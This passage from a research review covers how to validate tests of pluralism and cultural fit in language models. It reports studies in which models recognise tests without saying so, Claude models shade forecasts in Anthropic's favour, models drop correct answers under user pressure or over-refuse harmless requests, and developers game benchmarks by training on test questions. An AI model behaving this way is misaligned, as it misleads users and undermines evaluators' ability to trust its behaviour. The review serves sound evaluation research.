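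These rankings correlated only 0.31 on average with the models' answers to a standard values questionnaire (ranging from −0.08 to 0.72), while two versions of the questionnaire correlated 0.74 with each other. People's questionnaire answers did help predict which of the responses they identified with, so the two tests are not unrelated. However, the researchers scored prewritten responses, which a model might rarely write itself.

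Song and colleagues also gave the models demographic personas. The personas shifted the models' questionnaire answers in the ways that real groups differ, but not their likely responses to requests. A model that seems steerable in a survey may therefore give much the same advice whatever persona it has.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose between courses of action in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit. The models' choices correlated with their questionnaire answers at 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 people. Each correlation covers only ten values, so by our calculation the 95% confidence interval for a single correlation of 0.32 would be about −0.39 to 0.79. The difference between models and people therefore means little.

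The choices may also reveal less about values than they seem to. All ten models chose almost identically, and their average correlated with people's average at 0.99. This agreement could come from the way the options were worded by GPT-4o and a Qwen model, which wrote them. If the options representing power were usually bad advice, for example, models and people would avoid them whatever they valued.

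Questionnaires also have problems. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that one component explained 47.1% of the variation in scores. This component partly reflected how readily a model agreed with statements about feelings and bodily experiences. Two models might therefore get different scores because one is more willing to describe itself as if it were a person.

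Asking models to predict their own behaviour works poorly too. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on behaviour such as sycophancy and lying under pressure. The models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their actual behaviour. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking them how "capable AI agents in general" would behave did at least as well, at 0.28.

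Values can also affect answers to questions that don't mention them. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude models gave the AI bubble a lower probability of bursting when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic than when the user was considering one in OpenAI. A values questionnaire would be unlikely to reveal this difference.

A fairer comparison would measure a model's stated values and its advice in the same situation. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) does this by having a model first rate which values it should encourage in a scenario, then write advice for that scenario, both with and without a reasoning step. The size of any gap between values and advice may still depend on the subject. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports that the gap between six models' stated values and their actions varied by culture and topic.

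### Models that recognise a test

A model might also answer differently because it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for an internal signal that separates tests from ordinary use in six open-weight models. Given a random test question and a random real conversation, the signal at its best point in each model could be used to identify the test more than 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of this awareness, so testers cannot rely on models to mention it.

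The study did not measure whether recognising a test changes a model's answers about values. The closest evidence comes from Song and colleagues, who found that questionnaire items often make it obvious which value they measure. When they disguised the items, the models answered less consistently. But a model can recognise what a question measures without recognising that it is being tested. Researchers could separate the two by strengthening or weakening the model's internal signal for test recognition while keeping the question the same. Heidari and colleagues used this method to make models mention evaluation more often but did not apply it to value questions.

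### Finding other views and correcting the model

A user who gets a one-sided response can ask what opponents think, so a single reply may understate the range of views a product can give. However, the user has to suspect that something is missing. A test could count the views in the first reply and those that appear after a neutral follow-up such as "What would people who disagree say?"

Tests should also include user corrections, some right and some wrong. A model should change its answer if a user in Kerala correctly says that it has described the wrong wedding customs, but not if a user wrongly says that nobody in the city opposes car-free streets. A test that rewarded every change would reward sycophancy. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often models abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never do so on any subject, but the measured rate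 varied by subject.

There is less direct evidence about whether users manage to find other views or correct cultural mistakes. Longer studies with real users could help. In *AI and My Values* (2026), people talked to a chatbot for a month and then judged how well it had understood their values. A similar study could ask participants which views they had never encountered.

### A practical test of a product

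We propose a design that combines these methods. Testers would use the product itself and record the date, displayed model version, language, location, and whether memory and search were on. They would also send the same requests to a fixed version of the model through the API. If only the product's results changed, the cause would probably be a product update rather than a change in the judges.

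The requests should come from users in several countries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) shows that researchers can collect them without a company's help. It draws on 202,590 conversations that 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan exported from their accounts. Public collections of conversations are easier to obtain but skew towards casual use, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). That article also describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies and Anthropic collected the data.

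A random sample of conversations would contain few contested questions. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. At those rates, a sample of 10,000 conversations would include about 575 on these subjects and about one asking how to vote. Testers should therefore sample extra requests on contested subjects and weight the results to reflect normal use. They could also vary real requests systematically, as IssueBench does.

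Testers should run each request several times on the same day, to measure ordinary variation, and again every month. Suppose 60% of responses to 400 requests cover the main views one month, and 56% do the next. If the second month used 400 new requests, the difference would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the fall could easily be chance. Testers could usually detect smaller changes by repeating the same requests. They should also add some new ones each time in case developers train on the old ones. People from each country should judge at least a sample of the responses.

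### Evaluations with communities

People affected by a product can also help decide what to test. For example, residents who depend on adapted vehicles might ask a city's assistant about delivery times or parking, topics a researcher could overlook. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, runs Weval, a public platform where people can write and share their own tests of AI models. The nonprofit also surveys people in many countries about AI through its Global Dialogues.

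In India, the Pariksha and Samiksha projects bring community input into multilingual testing. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that such projects are still rare. Its audit covered 51 benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. With each language in each dataset counted separately, 56% of the material was translated from English. Researchers created most of the datasets, and only eight of the 51 benchmarks reported annotators' demographics.

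The audit also found that the benchmarks most rooted in local culture covered few languages. A company that wants one score for 50 countries may therefore choose a translated test, even if the test misses what people in those countries need. At the India AI Impact Summit, the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments called for stronger evaluation "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases".

Tests written by community volunteers may not represent the whole community. People with time to write tests may differ from their neighbours, and local organisers may leave out minorities. Volunteers can identify problems and explain what a good response would look like, but estimating how many residents share their views requires a representative sample.

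## What it takes to validate such a test

Suppose an assistant scores 0.40 on a test of how many views its responses cover, and its developer announces that the assistant represents people who disagree. Validating the test means showing that the score, which describes only some responses to some questions, supports this claim about how the assistant treats everyone who uses it.

Psychologists have faced this problem for decades because they cannot observe traits such as anxiety directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same score can be good evidence for one claim but not for another. A model's quiz score, for example, is better evidence that it has cultural knowledge than that it gives good advice.

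Validating a test is fairly easy when everyone accepts some outside measure as the standard. A school can check a multiple-choice spelling test against pupils' results in dictation. Pluralism and cultural fit have no such standard, so researchers have to work out what else should be true if the test measures the property, and then check whether it is. In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, scores on a test correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If scores also correlate with other students' ratings of how tense someone is, but not with career aims, anxiety is the better explanation.

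Failed predictions are harder to interpret, because the test may not measure the property, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. The theory is especially suspect for language models, because Cronbach and Meehl were writing about attributes of people. If a model's questionnaire answers don't predict its advice, the questionnaire may be bad, or the model may have no general values that shape both its answers and its advice.

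Cronbach and Meehl thought nobody should base final decisions on a test until there was evidence that it was valid. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow this advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Borrowing a well-known questionnaire therefore doesn't guarantee a valid test, even for people. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity also includes the social consequences of using scores. For example, if agencies bought assistants based on even-handedness scores and developers responded by making every reply vaguer, that would count against using the scores this way.

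### Five links between a score and a claim

For tests of language models, the argument has five main links:

- The questions cover the property, including the parts that are hard to ask about.
- Repeated and reworded versions of the test agree.
- Different tests of the same property agree.
- Tests of different properties can be told apart.
- The scores predict something that users experience.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found that strong evidence for one link doesn't carry over to the others. Earlier studies had mostly given models questionnaires written for people, so poor results might only have meant that the questions didn't suit models. Contreras wrote 300 new items about tendencies that vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Contreras had 25 models answer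 each item 30 times, then kept the 100 items that best measured five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

The questionnaire was very reliable. Cronbach's alpha, which is 1 when the items for a trait agree perfectly, was at least 0.93 for every trait, and two halves of the data produced nearly the same five traits. But when Contreras tested the same tendencies with short scenarios instead of statements, the models' rankings were unrelated to their rankings on the questionnaire, with an average correlation of −0.07.

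Contreras also collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate 300 of them. The models' questionnaire scores correlated with these ratings at only 0.09 on average (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noisy ratings don't explain this, because the correlation was −0.14 for guardedness, the trait people rated most consistently. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, scored slightly below average for guardedness on the questionnaire, but people rated its replies as much more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even this could be chance.

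These traits concern a model's manner, not its values, but questionnaires about values use similar statements. A researcher who had checked only this questionnaire's reliability would have thought it excellent.

### The multitrait-multimethod table

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a way to check both whether tests of the same property agree and whether tests of different properties differ. Researchers measure at least two properties, each by at least two methods, and put all the correlations between the scores in one table. Every score depends partly on the property and partly on the method, and the table helps separate these two influences.

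Here is an invented example, with correlations across a group of models. The two properties are how many views a response covers and how politically neutral it is. People and a model judge each rate both. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, meaning each test's correlation with a repeat of itself.

| | Coverage, people | Neutrality, people | Coverage, judge | Neutrality, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
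| Coverage, people | (0.85) | | | |
| Neutrality, people | 0.20 | (0.80) | | |
| Coverage, judge | 0.60 | 0.15 | (0.95) | |
| Neutrality, judge | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.70 | (0.95) |

People's and the judge's ratings of the same property correlate at 0.60 and 0.55. These correlations are well above zero, which is evidence of **convergent validity**. They are also higher than the correlations where both the property and the method differ (0.15 and 0.10), as they should be.

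They should then be higher than the correlations between different properties measured by the same method. People's ratings pass, with a correlation of only 0.20 between coverage and neutrality. The judge's ratings fail, because the same correlation is 0.70. The judge therefore lacks **discriminant validity**, the ability to tell different properties apart. (Campbell and Fiske also wanted the properties to relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method, but checking that takes at least three properties.)

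The judge may be reacting to something that raises both scores, such as a reply's length and polish. Its high reliability doesn't rule this out, because it would make the same mistake every time. A developer with only the judge's scores might take the 0.70 as proof that pluralistic models are also neutral.

Campbell and Fiske found few such tables in psychology, and in those they found, the method of measurement usually had a strong effect on the results. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

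### Applying the table to language models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They couldn't fill in a complete table, because nobody had designed the benchmarks to vary property and method systematically. Instead, they grouped benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure and compared the benchmarks' rankings of the models. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems.

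Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often correlated weakly, and some pairs correlated negatively. By contrast, benchmarks for reasoning and knowledge correlated about as strongly across the two groups as within each group, so they may not measure separate abilities.

A benchmark's method often mattered more to its results than the concept it was meant to measure. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14). When Desai and colleagues grouped formats only by whether a benchmark used a model judge, the coefficient for format rose to 0.53 and the effect of concept disappeared. One benchmark's results for gender bias were closer to its own results for racial bias than to other benchmarks' results for gender bias.

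The researchers also found that accuracy on BBQ, the benchmark of social stereotypes, correlated more closely with results on reasoning benchmarks than with results on other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong, though the passage doesn't contain the answer. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. This matters because companies often publish BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new model.

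Some benchmarks behaved as intended. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which is why researchers created separate tests of excessive refusal. The main patterns held both for models released before October 2024 and for models released after it.

Weak agreement between bias benchmarks doesn't prove that any of them is bad, since "bias" may cover several unrelated things. Strong agreement can also mislead, because a more capable model may do better on all of them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recommends latent factor models, which separate what several scores share from the error in each. But simple versions tend to measure a language model's size instead of a specific ability, according to work summarised in *Coordinates of Capability*.

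Desai and colleagues excluded benchmarks that need human raters, several turns of conversation or non-Latin scripts, so their results don't directly cover many tests of pluralism and cultural fit. But many of those tests use model judges, so they probably have similar methodological problems.

*Coordinates of Capability* proposes a table for this field, with rows for a model's position, pluralism and stability, and columns for direct questions, paraphrases, other languages and personas. The paper contains no new measurements. The persona column is a doubtful choice because, unlike a paraphrase, a persona is meant to change the model's answer.

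*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) has a completed table, but for psychological profiles of users, not models. Two tools' measurements of the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average. The paper attributes this to the tools producing different absolute values, but differences in scale don't affect a correlation. The tools must have differed on which users had more of each trait.

### How often researchers check their benchmarks

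For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

About 53% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, but a paper could meet this standard just by suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better than earlier designs did. About 35% compared their benchmark with others that measure a similar property, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting. These percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. The percentages also describe benchmarks in general, only 8% of which concerned alignment.

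Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers define the property they want to measure, measure only that property, choose representative questions, explain the limits of reused data, prepare for leaked questions, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the test's validity. Isolating the property is especially hard in tests such as Pluralis, where weak language skills or image recognition can also lower a score. Researchers can test those skills separately, then see how many cultural mistakes remain.

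### Checking a model judge

When a test uses a model judge, researchers have to validate the judge as well. They should start by comparing its ratings with those of people from the group concerned, since its ratings of etiquette in Tamil Nadu could match those of Americans and still be wrong. They also need to know how often members of the group agree with each other, because a judge can't match all of them when they disagree.

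Judges often agree poorly with people in multilingual and multicultural tests, particularly for languages with little training data and questions that depend on local context, according to Uppadhyay and colleagues' summary of earlier studies. Brazilian raters didn't clearly confirm the improvement measured by PLURAL's judge.

A judge can have high overall accuracy and still be useless. Suppose 10% of a model's replies are culturally inappropriate. A judge that approves every reply is right 90% of the time but catches none of the inappropriate ones. Researchers should therefore compare any judge with a trivial baseline like this one, and report separately how many bad replies the judge misses and how many good ones it wrongly flags.

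If they know both error rates, they can correct the result. A judge that catches 35% of bad replies and wrongly flags 2% of good ones would report a violation rate of

0.10 × 0.35 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 5.3%,

from which the true rate is (5.3 − 2) / (35 − 2) = 10%. But this correction works only if the error rates are the same for every model and language. In Pluralis they differed between careful and careless models. Researchers therefore need human ratings from each language and from models of varying quality.

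Researchers should also test the judge on models they didn't use to develop it. People often adjust a judge's instructions until its ratings match human ones, but the adjusted instructions may only work for the models they were tuned on. For a fair check, researchers should hold back all of a model's human ratings and compare the judge's scores with them afterwards. The correlation reported for OvertonBench's judge instead mixed human ratings with the judge's scores.

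Response length is another useful baseline. In Contreras's study, model judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in a reply, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A word count would have replaced much of the model judges' work, but people were apparently also reacting to something else.

Contreras also found that models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated more strongly with the judges' ratings (0.53) than with people's ratings (0.18). The correlation with the judges remained after adjusting for length and formatting. The difference between the two correlations was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that judges and the models they rate can share a bias. Adding more judges wouldn't reveal a bias that they all share.

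A final check is how often irrelevant changes, such as swapping the order of two responses, alter the judge's decision. *Coordinates of Capability* proposes reporting this as a rate. A low rate shows that the judge is consistent but not that its decisions are correct, since a judge that always chose the longer response would pick the same one in either order.

### Noise, rankings and sample size

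A model's score depends on which questions the testers chose, how they worded the instructions, who rated the responses and random variation between runs. If these sources are independent, the standard error of an average score is roughly

√(s²_question / n_question + s²_wording / n_wording + s²_rater / n_rater + s²_run / n_response),

where each s is the standard deviation from one source, and each n is the number of questions, wordings, raters or responses.

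Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, with standard deviations of 0.30 for questions, 0.05 for wordings, 0.10 for raters and 0.20 for runs. A test with 100 questions, one wording, three raters and one response per question has a standard error of about 0.084. Doubling the number of questions reduces it only to 0.081. Dividing the original 100 questions evenly among five wordings and ten raters reduces it to 0.053.

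Researchers can estimate each source of variation only if they let it vary. Nguyen and Ahmad included variation between runs in their noise-to-signal ratio, but they ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 at deterministic settings and recorded none. The model's answers may vary more in ordinary use.

Two models are easier to compare if they answer the same questions, because a hard question lowers both scores. For questions that a model either passes or fails, the number needed is roughly

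n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²,

where g is the gap between the models' pass rates and d is the share of questions that only one of them passes. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. If one model passes 60% and another 64%, and only one of them passes on 20% of the questions, the test needs about 970 questions. With a different set for each model, it would need about 2,300 per model. With the same rate of disagreement, a shared test of 60 questions could reliably detect only gaps of about 15 percentage points. These are minimums, since they ignore variation between wordings and raters.

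Rankings need intervals too, and researchers can calculate them with a bootstrap. This method repeatedly draws a new sample from the original questions, with some questions appearing more than once, and ranks the models again each time. If a model's rank falls between second and seventh in 95% of the samples, a table that lists it only as fourth is misleading. Researchers can resample the raters and wordings in the same way.

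Multitrait-multimethod tables require many models. By our calculation, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.92 with eight models and from 0.39 to 0.75 with 53. Even the second interval is too narrow if many of the models are related. Desai and colleagues allowed for related models by resampling whole model families.

### Preregistration and gaming

Researchers can also find a false effect by trying enough methods. Five wordings, three ways of obtaining answers and two distance measures give 30 possible results. If there were no real effect and the results were independent, at least one would have a 79% chance of looking statistically significant at the 5% level. Results from the same models are correlated, so the true chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

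Preregistration reduces this problem by having researchers publish their plan before they collect data. Contreras did this, then listed every departure from the plan and treated later analyses as exploratory. A validation study can also state in advance which correlations should be high and which should be low. Cronbach and Meehl similarly required researchers who change a theory after a failed prediction to test the new version on new data.

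A developer can still raise a model's score without improving the property being measured, most simply by training on the questions. Bean and colleagues point out that questions are likely to leak into training data even when developers act in good faith. When many people work to improve results on one benchmark, they also tend to adopt methods that suit that benchmark in particular. Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that training on the English version of a test may also improve a model's results on the translations, and that checks for matching text would miss this.

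Secret questions help detect memorisation. When researchers wrote new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, models' scores dropped significantly. But secret questions don't stop developers from exploiting the scoring rule, for instance by padding responses to raise their coverage.

Before publishing a test, researchers could run it on deliberately bad systems, such as one that produces long lists of opinions, one that spreads its answers evenly over the options, and one that refuses everything. If any of them outscores a serious model, the scoring rule probably needs to change.

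### What to report and what is missing

Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum standard for reporting results on pluralism. Researchers should state:

- which kind of pluralism they claim
- who the human reference is and how they sampled those people
- how they collected the human judgments and the candidate responses
- how they obtained the model's responses or probabilities
- which measure tests the claim
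- for subgroups, the number of people and the uncertainty, alongside the overall result

They add that the method of averaging should suit the claim. Counting every observation equally gives large groups more weight, counting every group equally gives small groups more influence, and reporting the worst result shows whom the model serves badly.

This standard would make clear what the researchers measured, but it doesn't require evidence that other tests give similar results or that the score predicts users' experience. Cronbach and Meehl also wanted a test's developers to say how they interpret the score, how well supported they think that interpretation is, and why.

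Wu and Bodhwani also mapped the 29 of their 70 works that met their criteria. Some works appear more than once, so the numbers add up to 38:

| Kind of pluralism | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The two zeros for Overton pluralism are the clearest gap. The zero for steerable pluralism means less, because an instruction to adopt a general perspective often doesn't refer to any population. The map doesn't show whether the subgroup studies had enough people to support their conclusions.

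Wu and Bodhwani suggest filling the main gap by asking several well-sampled groups the same contested question, collecting each group's views, and asking members which views they consider reasonable. A model would get credit for a group's view only if real members supported it, so it would get no credit for repeating a stereotype.

The table below gives our assessment of the evidence for each of the five links. "Some" means studies support the link but leave important gaps, "mixed" means results conflict, "poor" means results mostly count against the link, and "little" means hardly anyone has tested it. Few researchers have tested whether scores predict users' experience. The main exceptions are studies in which people rate the models' responses.

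| Family of tests | Questions cover the property | Repeats and rewordings agree | Other tests of the property agree | Distinct from other properties | Predicts users' experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching survey answers | Some: established survey questions | Mixed: layout can change answers | Poor: depends on how testers obtain answers | Little | Little |
| Covering people's views | Some: people supply the views | Mixed: order changes with the questions | Poor: two tests disagreed about which model was better | Little: only seven models compared | Some: people rate how well responses represent them |
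| Political balance | Some: mostly American topics | Mixed: judges differ on some models | Little | Little | Some: people rate perceived slant |
| Maps of cultural values | Some: two axes omit most variation | Poor: tone and layout move models | Mixed: Western lean recurs, exact positions don't | Poor: scores partly reflect readiness to agree | Poor: answers are a weak guide to advice |
| Cultural quizzes | Some: facts only | Little | Mixed: scores depend on format | Some: rankings differ from general quizzes | Little |
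| Cultural conduct | Some: local teams write the situations | Mixed: repeated responses get different ratings | Poor: automated evaluator misses violations | Little: language errors also lower scores | Little |
| Steering towards a group | Some: a few traits, countries and communities | Little | Poor: questionnaire shifts don't carry over to advice | Little | Mixed: people noticed improvement in two of three countries |
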